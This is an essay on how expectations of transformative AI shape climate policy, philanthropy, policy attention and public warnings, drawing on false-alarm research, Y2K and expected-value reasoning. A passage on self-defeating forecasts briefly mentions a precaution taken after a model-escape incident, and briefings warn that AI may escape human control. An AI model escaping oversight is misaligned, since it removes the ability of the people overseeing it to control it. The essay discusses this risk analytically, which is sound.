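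Ordinary people do not seem to give up easily on cutting emissions when they hear about a possible technological fix. In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) gave some of their 2,509 US participants balanced information about solar geoengineering and found no evidence that it changed average support for emissions cuts. However, a balanced summary is less tempting than a technology executive's confident promise, and the participants did not own coal plants that emissions cuts would threaten.

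The closest experiment on AI is Brodeur, Cook and Valenta's *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), which randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read good news about AI and the environment, bad news, or nothing. The good news, mainly about saving energy in buildings, raised people's belief that AI would help the environment by about 21 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies fell by 4 points, from about 42, but the change was not statistically significant. Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling, one way to save energy now, rose by 15 points. The study did not ask about carbon taxes or coal plants, and saving energy in buildings is a much smaller benefit than AI fixing the climate would be.

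The hope that technology will solve climate change is also older than the current enthusiasm for AI. *The most dangerous climate argument today isn't denial, it's delay* (ScheerPost, 2026) describes a 2024 survey of more than 1,500 Americans, in which large parts of the public held beliefs that fit common arguments for delay. One such argument is that technology will eventually solve the problem. If people who believe this expected less from AI, they might put their hopes in nuclear fusion instead, and the delay would not be a harm caused by expecting transformative AI.

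These studies provide little evidence about the few people who decide how fast to build data centres or close power stations. A company that profits from delay may repeat an argument its managers do not believe. To show deterrence among these decision-makers, a researcher would need internal documents, or a case in which a government weakened a climate rule and cited future AI as the reason.

Policy design can reduce the danger even if nobody knows how large it is. *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions* (Ampah, Jin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments set separate requirements for cutting emissions and for removing carbon, so that a promise of one cannot excuse a failure in the other. Governments could likewise refuse to count emissions savings from AI towards a target until they have happened.

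### What data centres add

*CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports forecasts from the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *World Energy Outlook 2026*. The IEA expects data centres' carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 70% by 2030 and their electricity use to double, to about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. Average emissions per unit of electricity would therefore fall by about 15%, which is not nearly enough to offset the growth in use. The IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for US data centres in 2030, coal to supply nearly half in China, and renewable sources to supply about 70% in the European Union.

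Data centres' emissions are still small next to the world's other emissions. IEA (2025) put their emissions from electricity at up to 500 million tonnes in 2035, or 1.5% of all emissions from energy. But data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, while world demand for electricity grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The energy needed for each AI task is falling quickly, but people are using AI more, and for tasks that need more energy.

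Most of these emissions come from the technology itself rather than from expectations about it. An idle data centre uses little electricity, so one that emits a lot is probably doing work that somebody wants today. Expectations cause emissions when companies train models they would not build if they had lower hopes for AI, and when manufacturers make chips that nobody turns out to need. They would also add emissions if a government let gas plants run for longer because it believed AI would make up for the damage. The IEA's totals do not separate emissions caused by expectations from the rest.

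### The best case for AI and the climate

AI could help a great deal with climate change. It can forecast wind and sunshine so that grids waste less power, search for better battery materials and warn people of floods. Sam Altman of OpenAI has written of "fixing the climate" with nearly limitless intelligence. Elsayed-Ali (2025) finds such predictions wildly optimistic but agrees that AI could help countries meet important climate targets if governments limit its environmental harm.

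The strongest case for accepting the emissions from today's data centres relies on AI speeding up research. Qureshi (2026) notes in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that some researchers think automation could fit a century of progress into a decade. If that progress included very cheap clean power, the emissions would seem worth accepting.

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, tried to add up the effects. They put AI into DICE, a standard economic model of climate change, and considered two possibilities. In one, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did. In the other, AI is transformative, with growth like that of an industrial revolution. The model counts the emissions from computing, the emissions that AI saves when people apply it, and the extra emissions of a larger economy. With weak climate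 policy, it gives these results:

| | No AI | Modest AI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in income per person in 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100, billion tonnes | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's economic gains lost to climate costs | – | about a fifth | about a quarter |

In this model, transformative AI makes climate policy more important. If AI resembles an industrial revolution and governments do little, the warming it causes is equivalent to a permanent loss of 26% of world consumption. Using AI to adapt to a hotter climate reduces the loss only to 23%. The best carbon tax reduces it to 2.5%, and the tax and adaptation together reduce it to 1%.

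Climate policy also makes AI a better investment, because an economy less damaged by warming earns more from AI. When Ye and colleagues require warming to stay below 2°C, the best share of output to invest in transformative AI in 2100 rises from 5.1% to 12.7%. This is the opposite of what Schmidt's choice between AI and constraint would suggest.

The model may underestimate the best case because it has no separate energy industry, so it cannot show AI inventing a new source of power that replaces coal and gas. Ye and colleagues calculated that transformative AI would need to cut emissions per dollar of output by about 90% to cancel out its emissions, a change comparable to going from Pakistan's level to Sweden's. Sweden, which has an effective carbon tax, took 26 years to make a cut of that size. AI that compressed a century of research into a decade might find the necessary inventions sooner,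 but people would still have to build the power stations and grids.

Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports an IEA finding that energy companies are struggling to adopt AI tools that could cut emissions, while electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in one year. A government that wants AI to help cut emissions could do more by helping grid operators use existing tools than by waiting for better ones.

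### Philanthropy and careers

Charitable funders and career advisers have moved towards AI more openly than governments have. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on doing good with their careers, announced in 2025 that it would put its new effort into helping people work on AGI, while keeping its existing articles on other problems online. Qureshi's article for the charity defends ranking AI ahead of other problems.

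Qureshi's defence is that the stakes are extremely high, because AI could cause human extinction or permanently take power away from people; that the matter is urgent, because AGI within ten years is "surprisingly plausible"; and that few people are working on it. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people focus on the most important dangers from AI, far fewer than work on climate change, so one more person should make a bigger difference. Qureshi adds that weaker AI could still help someone design a biological weapon, so part of the argument still holds if AGI comes late. She also says that the charity has warned of catastrophic risks from AI since 2016, so its interest predates ChatGPT.

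It is harder to establish what the shift displaced. Coefficient Giving, a large funder that was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, pays for work on both AI and global health. In 2024 it helped start a fund of more than $100 million against lead poisoning. Early in 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety, and around the same time it announced $120 million for work on economic growth and scientific progress. A funder with growing resources can expand in several areas at once, but no budget records what the money for its AI grants would otherwise have funded.

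Suppose a foundation moves $50 million from malaria nets to AI safety, and that nets save one life for every $5,000. The nets would have saved 10,000 lives. With 8 billion people alive, the AI grants would save as many lives on average if they lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 800,000. If the foundation thinks dangerous AI has only a 10% chance of arriving while the research is still useful, the grants must lower the risk of extinction in that case by one in 80,000 to save the same number.

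Researchers can count malaria deaths, but nobody can check whether a grant has reduced the risk of extinction from AI, even by the tiny amount that would justify moving money from malaria to AI risk. Many funders will think that amount is easy to achieve, but a grant might even increase the risk. The AI Now Institute argues that the people who warn most loudly about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. If even some grants have that effect, a foundation can't assume that its money will achieve at least a tiny reduction in risk. This uncertainty is a better objection to moving the money than the low probability of extinction, which the calculation already takes into account.

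As in radiology, a career change does little harm when another applicant fills the job, but a small field that loses one of its few specialists may be set back for years. A programmer who leaves an advertising company for AI safety takes nothing from work on malaria or climate change. To measure the harm, 80,000 Hours would have to ask the people it advises what they would have done otherwise and find out who did that work instead.

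### Whether talk of AGI distracts governments

Critics say that expecting AGI also draws public attention away from the harms of existing AI, such as fraud, surveillance and biased decisions about loans or jobs. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" and says that it gives governments an excuse to do nothing while existing AI affects people's lives. The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller makes the charge in the title of a paper, *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*. Britain's House of Lords said that fears of human extinction were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

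The critics partly disagree with their opponents about AI itself. Someone who thinks AGI is an illusion will see any time spent on it as wasted. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called for less talk of an AI doomsday, argues instead that a large enough danger deserves attention even if it is unlikely. Researchers can test whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another without settling that disagreement.

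*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants in each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another about its immediate harms, and another about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated several possible effects of AI. The 4,800 participants in the last experiment rated how capable AI was of causing each effect, how likely the effect was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

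The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment they slightly increased it. In the second, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third experiment, which was larger, the estimate was instead a rise of 0.11 points, precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

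This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't push present harms out of people's minds. Hoes says in a University of Zurich announcement that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which leaves open the possibility that it does in some places.

Participants who rate risks on a scale do not have to choose between them. They can give extinction and biased hiring software nine points each, but a parliamentary committee with 20 days for hearings on AI cannot spend 15 on both. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks, which does require a choice, but the participants gave up nothing by ranking one risk below another. Reading five headlines also takes only a few minutes, whereas a minister may hear about AGI from advisers and company executives for years. Finally, the experiments tested whether one AI risk displaces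 another, not whether AI displaces problems unrelated to it, as it would if a government moved money from flood defences to AI.

*Attention on existential risk from AI*, a forum post by someone who works in AI governance, looks at policy and budgets for signs that warnings of extinction distracted from other harms of AI. It uses data from 2023, when those warnings suddenly became prominent. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. In 2021, the Ford Foundation promised $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023, the foundation promised the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year.

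One counterexample is the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to human extinction and one dealt with threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with such present harms. That division of labour is reasonable only if those other bodies do the work.

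The post also compares web searches. When search interest in extinction from AI rose, interest in copyright fell somewhat and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose, with little clear change for most other topics. Other causes could explain these patterns, as the post notes. Its grant data end only months after the warnings began, and foundations often take longer than that to change course.

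Interest in both kinds of risk may have grown because ChatGPT made AI as a whole more prominent. If so, the attention may have been drawn away from subjects outside AI. Bellamy, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and communication*, find that newspaper coverage of carbon removal has fallen by 24% a year since 2021. They link this partly to declining attention to climate change overall. They do not blame AI, and wars or the cost of living could explain the decline just as well as AI could.

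*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention have moved. Researchers could help settle this by comparing records of committee hearings and regulators' staffing across governments that have spent different amounts of time on AGI.

### When the shift is justified

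Moving effort to AI is justified when the last dollar spent there does more good than it would have done elsewhere. How far the shift should go depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose that each doubling of spending on a problem adds the same amount of good. Suppose also that work on transformative AI would be three times as valuable as work on all other problems together if such AI arrives in time, and worthless if it doesn't. If p is the chance that it arrives, the best share of effort to give to AI is

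3p / (1 + 3p)

| Chance that transformative AI arrives in time | Best share for AI | Share for other problems |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 77% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 100% | 75% | 25% |

Even someone certain that transformative AI will arrive would still give a quarter of all effort to other problems, because the first dollars spent on each problem do the most good. Raising the probability of its arrival from 10% to 50% moves 37% of all effort away from those other problems. Whether that shift is a mistake depends on which probability the evidence supports.

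These shares apply to everyone's combined effort. If the world spent 1% on AI when it ought to spend 23%, a small foundation could give all its money to AI safety without pushing the total above 23%. A government could not do the same, because nobody else would pay for its schools and flood defences. The foundation's argument also weakens as others join in. If the few thousand people whom 80,000 Hours counts became a few hundred thousand, advisers who had sent everyone towards AI would have reason to send some of them back to other problems.

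The remaining effort should not be spread evenly either. A malaria net protects a child this year, so expecting transformative AI by 2035 barely reduces its value. Basic research that would produce a drug in 2045 loses more value, since AI may find the drug first. The benefits of emission cuts also come slowly, but if Ye and colleagues are right, the cuts are worth more with transformative AI than without it.

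## What public warnings and promises do

Anyone who expects transformative AI soon has to decide whether to tell people, and telling them can change how they act. Burdette and Demelash found that leaders are more likely to attack if they believe AGI will be decisive, which led Jack Clark of Anthropic to pose a dilemma. Policy experts could explain to leaders how powerful AI may become, which would help them prepare but might also make them more willing to attack or race. Or the experts could mostly avoid the subject and hope that AI brings stability when it arrives. Clark expects most people to answer that keeping leaders uninformed is crazy, but he does not think this settles the matter.

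Leaders will soon hear about transformative AI anyway, because companies advertise their plans and forecasters publish their predicted dates. If careful experts stay quiet, leaders will hear mostly from people with something to sell. Clark seems to lean towards speaking up. In the same newsletter, he praised how clearly one book argued that superhuman AI would ruin humanity, although he is more optimistic than its authors.

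A warning also contains several claims, and some are more dangerous than others. An adviser can tell a president that AI may soon do most office work, or may escape human control, without adding that whoever builds it first will dominate the world. Clark notes that if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up. An adviser who believes this can say so, and the briefing will be honest and calming. The dilemma remains for an adviser who expects power to shift suddenly, because an honest briefing would have to include the claim most likely to start a war.

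### Forecasts that change what they predict

A *self-fulfilling* forecast makes the event it predicts more likely, and a *self-defeating* forecast makes it less likely. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster depends on the published forecast f, and that without a warning people behave as if f were 0. If the warning sets off a race, the chance might be 0.2 + 0.5f. If it leads to precautions, the chance might be 0.6 − 0.5f. A forecaster who wants to be right has to publish a number that is still correct after people have reacted to it:

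f = 0.2 + 0.5f gives f = 0.4

f = 0.6 − 0.5f also gives f = 0.4

The first warning raises a danger from 20% to 40%, while the second lowers one from 60% to 40%. A forecast of 40% is accurate in both cases, so even a perfect record of accuracy would not show whether a forecaster had done good or harm by publishing.

The founding of OpenAI looks like a self-fulfilling forecast. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. They helped found OpenAI that December, and the success of its ChatGPT later pushed Google to release competing products sooner. In 2023 Altman said Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about superhuman AI, had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI and had helped its rival DeepMind get funding. Altman may have been teasing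 a critic, and other companies might have built similar systems a few years later. But the 2015 email shows that one of his motives was fear that Google would get there first.

Self-defeating forecasts are harder to document because the predicted event does not happen. If no model escapes now that OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, people who predicted escapes may seem to have worried about nothing, even if their predictions helped to prevent one. But OpenAI took that precaution after an incident, so forecasts were at most part of the reason. Anthropic's early declaration that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research is a purer case of acting on a forecast, but nobody knows yet whether it will prevent harm.

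### Who gains from high expectations

A company that persuades investors AGI is near can raise more money on better terms. *AGI Hype*, a forum post, argues that companies also have a political motive. In its view, rules aimed at AGI suit the industry best if AGI never comes, because companies can then sell ordinary AI while regulators neglect copyright, transparency and the concentration of power. The post also accuses the industry of stretching the term, which would make the promise of AGI easier to keep. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but a later definition, which the post takes from leaked documents, requires only performance comparable to people's across a broad range of tasks.

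Rules for AGI may be less convenient for companies than the post supposes. Companies required to test powerful models before release would spend time and money on the tests even if none of those models ever amounted to AGI.

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay, who studies international security at Georgia Tech, points out that defence contractors and procurement offices building expensive AI weapons also benefit from talk of a Chinese or Russian victory. He suspects that established AI firms favour safety rules partly because they hold back smaller competitors. Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero because he holds, on philosophical grounds, that computers do not care about anything. That estimate is very hard to reconcile with the pace of progress METR measured in 2026, but his account of who benefits does not depend on it.

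People can profit from a claim that is true and that they sincerely believe. One commenter on *AGI Hype* said their own reasons for thinking AGI is imminent do not change even if dishonest people gain by predicting it. The post's author accepted that AGI might be near and asked only that policymakers not rely on the industry's word alone.

How much that word is worth depends on what a company would have said if AGI were far away. Suppose an investor gives AGI within five years a 20% chance, and a chief executive then announces that it is coming. If the executive would make the announcement 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the investor's estimate should rise to

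(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27%

If the executive would make the announcement either way, the estimate should stay at 20%. So a motive to exaggerate makes a claim weaker evidence for AGI, but does not turn it into evidence against AGI. The same warning deserves more weight when a researcher gives up a well-paid job to issue it, because someone who didn't believe the warning would have less reason to give up the salary.

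### Whether warnings helped the race along

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, blames people who warn about AI as well as those who sell it. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who wanted to slow AI down sped it up by insisting that language models would soon change the world. He says this gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival.

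Marcus's main example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Dario Amodei refused to let the military use the company's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human oversight, and Pete Hegseth turned to OpenAI, which signed a contract that Marcus considers full of loopholes. Marcus suggests that hype was "perhaps in part" why Hegseth was so aggressive. This link is weak, since Hegseth's January memorandum did not mention AGI and officials may want the best models simply because they have seen them work. Altman's remarks about the founding of OpenAI are better evidence for Marcus's general charge, although they concern a few founders, not the White House.

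Marcus also assumes that the warnings were badly wrong about timing. In 2025 he thought timelines of two to three years didn't "pass the sniff test", citing AI failures such as miscounting letters and breaking the rules of chess. That list is now out of date. If AGI does arrive within a few years, the warnings may have sped up its arrival but also given people advance notice. Marcus wants people to prepare, and thinks that even 10 to 20 years would not be long.

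### What false alarms do to trust

Marcus fears that people will ignore the warning when AGI does arrive, as the villagers in the fable ignored the boy who had cried wolf. Researchers have tested this idea on tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms in the United States. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm rates. When the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and injuries 14–32% higher, other things being equal. False alarms and short notice did about equal harm, so the weather service could not have reduced casualties by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tornadoes, or the reverse.

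Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether people took shelter. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a warning what they had done. A county's actual false alarm rate predicted whether people took protective action, but it did not predict how common they thought false alarms were. People may become less likely to respond to warnings after repeated false alarms, even if they don't keep track of them.

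Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), however, found in *Cry Wolf Effect?* that actual false alarm rates did not predict whether people took protective action. They surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, and those who thought false alarms were more common were even somewhat more likely to protect themselves. But about 30% of the respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, and the average false alarm rate was nearly 90%, so the surveys included few people who were used to reliable warnings.

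*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) varied the false alarm rate in an experiment where participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, participants followed the advice less when 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms than when there were nine fewer false alarms, though the effect was moderate. In another experiment, reported in *Weathering Climate Change*, farmers who experienced false alarms made worse decisions in later rounds and said they would pay less for a real forecasting service.

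These studies suggest that false alarms reduce trust somewhat, though less consistently than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies. The studies are an imperfect guide to AI because a tornado warning proves right or wrong within hours and a resident may hear dozens of them, whereas a forecast of AGI can take years to resolve. People may therefore judge AI forecasters by one memorable mistake.

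### The year 2000 problem

Successful precautions can make a sound warning look like a false alarm. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so computers might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300–500 billion worldwide finding and fixing such errors, and when 2000 came, very little went wrong. People still disagree about whether the spending was a success or a waste.

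The economist John Quiggin had predicted that Y2K would be a non-event. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2004) argues that most of the money spent on preparations was wasted, because countries that prepared much less had no serious trouble either. Italy's official committee first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, as computers began handling later dates, but reportedly no critical system failed that year. Quiggin thinks governments should have concluded that few would fail in 2000, and fixed most faults only as they appeared.

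Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte's international Y2K consulting, draws the opposite conclusion. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) lists serious faults that engineers found beforehand. When a Swedish nuclear plant set its clocks forward as a test, the computers shut down the reactor. In Britain, uncorrected software gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

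Thomas attributes the luck of unprepared countries to others, who had pressed suppliers to correct their products and developed cheap tools for repairing old code. Quiggin replies that Australia could then have waited for those corrections too. But not every country could have waited, because someone had to pay for the first repairs. Some countries may also have had more trouble than they admitted. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's Y2K committee, said many people abroad had been too embarrassed to report their problems.

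Although their conclusions differ, Quiggin accepts that a few critical systems needed fixing in advance, and Thomas accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat. Hospital software was worth correcting early, but office microwave ovens, which Quiggin recalls people being told to check, were not worth checking. It is too late to work out how much of the money went on useful work. Australia spent about A$12 billion, and its government's 17-page report on the programme did not compare costs with benefits. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin found in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

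Quiggin's explanation for the overspending applies to AI as well. Officials who argued for doing less would have got little credit for saving money and most of the blame for any failure, while those who argued for doing more were safe because a quiet New Year could count as a success. The alarm itself was also a danger. Australia's Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

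### When a dated forecast fails

AI forecasters have already missed some dates. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a forum post from late 2025, complains that the forecast behind *AI 2027* had slipped to 2029 and that Metaculus had moved from 2030 to 2033 within a year. The post compares this with Elon Musk's yearly announcements that Tesla's cars would drive themselves within about a year.

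How much trust a miss should cost depends on how confident the forecast was. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable, so that events happen as often as predicted, or an alarmist, so that they happen only a fifth as often. The reader's trust, meaning the probability that the forecaster is reliable, starts at 50% and then changes as follows:

| Stated chance of the event | Trust if it does not happen | Trust if it happens |
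|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6% | 83% |
| 50% | 36% | 83% |
| 10% | 48% | 83% |

In this example, a confident forecaster gains no more from being right than a cautious one, and loses far more from being wrong. The AI Futures Project's forecast of AI that beats top experts before 2028 is close to the middle row. If no such AI exists by then, readers should trust the group somewhat less but would have no good reason to ignore it. Readers who remember only the year will probably react as if the forecast had been near certain.

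People can also lose trust at a bad moment. The 2025 post says that AGI is "not even close", but within months new evidence led forecasters to move their dates earlier. Anyone who had stopped listening when the dates slipped would have missed this. A commenter on the post accepted that overconfident forecasts would damage credibility, but thought a 10% chance of AGI was enough to justify work on AI safety. The commenter wanted a return to stressing uncertainty, but worried that this might weaken the warning when it mattered.

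### Ways of speaking that do less harm

The weather research suggests that stating a probability does not have to weaken a warning. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance and the quality of decisions. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* used a game in which players could pay to avoid a possible loss. Players were more willing to take unusual precautions when they saw a probability than when they received a flat instruction, because the instruction implied false certainty and lost credibility when it proved wrong. Combining a probability with a recommendation had most of the benefits of both.

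Ugarov (2023), in *Lives Saved versus Time Lost*, estimates that tornado warnings that give probabilities would bring almost twice the net benefit of yes-or-no warnings. Most people he surveyed expected to act once the chance of a tornado nearby reached 20%, though they might act differently in a real warning. AI forecasters can't check their probabilities against thousands of past cases, as weather forecasters can, so a range reflects their uncertainty better than a single figure. The range should appear in the headline, since many people will read nothing else.

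Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds, and by when. Gartner's estimate for 1999 could have served as such a test, but governments had not agreed to cut spending if the year was quiet. An AI forecaster might write: "We give AGI by the end of 2029 a 40–60% chance. If by the end of 2027 AI still cannot complete month-long software projects unaided, we will lower that to 20–30%." Readers could then tell a planned revision from an excuse. The condition has to be precise enough for outsiders to check. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. He later said this was true at Anthropic and some other companies, though not on every team, but outsiders could not easily check that. Forecasters can also be open about their misses. *False alarms and near misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023) advises that transparency can reduce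 scepticism about both the message and the agency that sends it.

A forecaster can also state which actions the forecast does not justify. The imaginary forecast above could add that even a 60% chance of AGI by 2029 is no reason to bomb a data centre, close a medical school or empty a pension account. Each of those decisions also depends on questions other than when AGI arrives, such as whether an attack would work or whether savings would still be useful. None of the weather studies tested this kind of statement, and a leader who already wants to attack may ignore it. It would probably be most useful to readers who accept the forecast but have not yet decided what to do about it.

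## Weighing false alarms against missed warnings

People who agree on a forecast may still disagree about how much an action would help and what its drawbacks would be. Others may want the same action despite making different forecasts.

### A rule for uncertain warnings

An action is worth taking when

p × L × a > c

Here p is the probability of the event, L is the loss it would cause, a is the share of that loss the action would avert, and c is the action's full cost. The full cost includes any harm the action does, such as deaths in a war or the trust that forecasters lose after a false alarm. Dividing both sides by L × a gives the probability above which the action pays:

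p > c / (L × a)

Suppose transformative AI would cause a loss of 100 if it arrived and nobody had prepared. A security standard for AI companies causes a loss of 1 and prevents 20% of the loss from AI. It is worth having if p, the probability that transformative AI arrives, is above 1 / (100 × 0.2), or 5%. A strike on a rival's data centres causes a loss of 60, mostly from deaths and the danger of a wider war, and prevents 30% of the loss from AI. It would be worth carrying out only if p were above 60 / (100 × 0.3), or 200%, which is impossible.

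| Probability of the event | Net gain from the security standard | Net gain from the strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.8 | −59.7 |
| 5% | 0 | −58.5 |
| 20% | 3 | −54 |
| 50% | 9 | −45 |
| 100% | 19 | −30 |

Even a government that is certain the event will come would lose 60 to save 30 by striking. Belief in imminent AI raises only p, which cannot exceed 1, so it does not justify every urgent action. To defend this strike, someone would have to show that it would avert more than 60% of the loss, or that the loss would be above 200. Those are claims about military power and what AI can do, and a short timeline is not evidence for either.

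The rule can also be used to compare the two kinds of mistake. If a government adopts the security standard and the event never happens, it loses the 1 it spent. If it rejects the standard and the event happens, it is worse off by 19, which is the 20 it could have averted minus the 1 it saved. A missed warning is therefore 19 times as costly as a false alarm, so the standard is worth adopting even when a false alarm is almost 19 times as likely. A government that acts on a 5% probability should expect the precaution to prove unnecessary 19 times out of 20. As with the year 2000 problem, the fact that nothing happened would not show that the money was wasted.

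Modest precautions can also weaken the case for drastic ones. Once the standard has cut the loss from 100 to 80, a strike that averts 30% of the remaining loss prevents 24 instead of 30.

### When to wait for evidence

The simple rule compares acting now with never acting, but a government can often wait for more evidence. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements soon all but ruled that out. Launching a deflection mission based on the early estimate would have been premature.

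Suppose a government can take an action that costs 10 and would halve a loss of 100 from an event that has a 30% chance of happening. Acting now has an expected gain of 0.3 × 50 − 10 = 5, so under the simple rule the government should act. Waiting a year might still be better, depending on what the government would learn in that time and how much the delay would reduce the benefit.

| Choice | Expected gain |
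|---|---|
| Act now | 5.0 |
| Wait for reliable evidence, when acting late still averts 40 | 9.0 |
| Wait for reliable evidence, when acting late averts only 20 | 3.0 |
| Wait for evidence that reveals only half of the real dangers, when acting late averts 40 | 4.5 |
| Act now, with 8 of the 10 recoverable after a false alarm | 10.6 |

In this example, waiting is better only if the evidence is good and arrives early enough to use. An action that the government can mostly undo is better than waiting in every row. This favors a one-year pause in recruitment over closing a medical school, and a leave of absence over dropping out. But inaction can be irreversible too, since a government cannot secure a model after thieves have copied it.

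The philosopher Toby Ord expects the arrival date of transformative AI to remain uncertain until the events are upon us, when only blunt responses will remain. He seems right about the date. But evidence about narrower questions, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network, may arrive earlier, and many decisions depend more on those questions than on the date.

### Numbers that people cannot agree on

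Many people doubt that anyone can give a value for p. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject using such calculations to set AI policy. An insurer can price a car policy from records of past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. There is no such record or precise model for catastrophes caused by AI. The estimates are therefore personal judgments, and they often differ by a factor of ten or more.

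However, people can agree on an action without agreeing on a probability. The security standard is worth adopting if p is above 5%, so someone who puts p at 10% and someone who puts it at 90% should both favour it. Both should also oppose the strike. They will disagree about an action whose threshold lies between their estimates, such as a licensing scheme that costs 8, averts 20% of the loss and has a threshold of 40%.

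This only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, who have similar doubts about the other terms. Limiting powerful AI to a few licensed companies might make it easier to control, or might create a single point of failure. If the scheme is equally likely to avert 30% of the loss or to add 10% to it, it averts 10% on average, and the threshold rises from 40% to 80%. A small change in the guess for *a*, the share of the loss averted, can matter as much as a large change in the timeline.

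Very large losses cause a different problem. Some people would put the loss from human extinction at a million rather than 100, because it would also prevent all future lives. Then even if the chance of extinction were only 0.1%, and a strike would avert only 10% of the loss, the expected benefit would be

0.001 × 1,000,000 × 0.1 = 100

That is more than the strike's cost of 60. By choosing a large enough L, a person can justify almost anything.

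A partial remedy is to count vast losses on both sides. If the strike also added one in 10,000 to the chance of a nuclear war that ended humanity, its expected harm would rise by 100, to 160, and the strike would again fail the test. But the answer would then depend on two tiny probabilities that nobody can measure, which is a poor basis for a strike that is certain to kill people.

The rule also doesn't account for who would be harmed. Most of the harm from a strike would fall on people who live or work near the target and had no say in either country's AI programme. Narayanan and Kapoor object for a similar reason to policies that restrict freedom, such as compulsory licences for AI developers. They think a state should not limit people's liberty based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, whereas funding better defences restricts nobody. The principle also counts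 against leaving AI companies alone, because if a company builds a dangerous system, people who never agreed to the risk have to live with it.

### The cost of complacency

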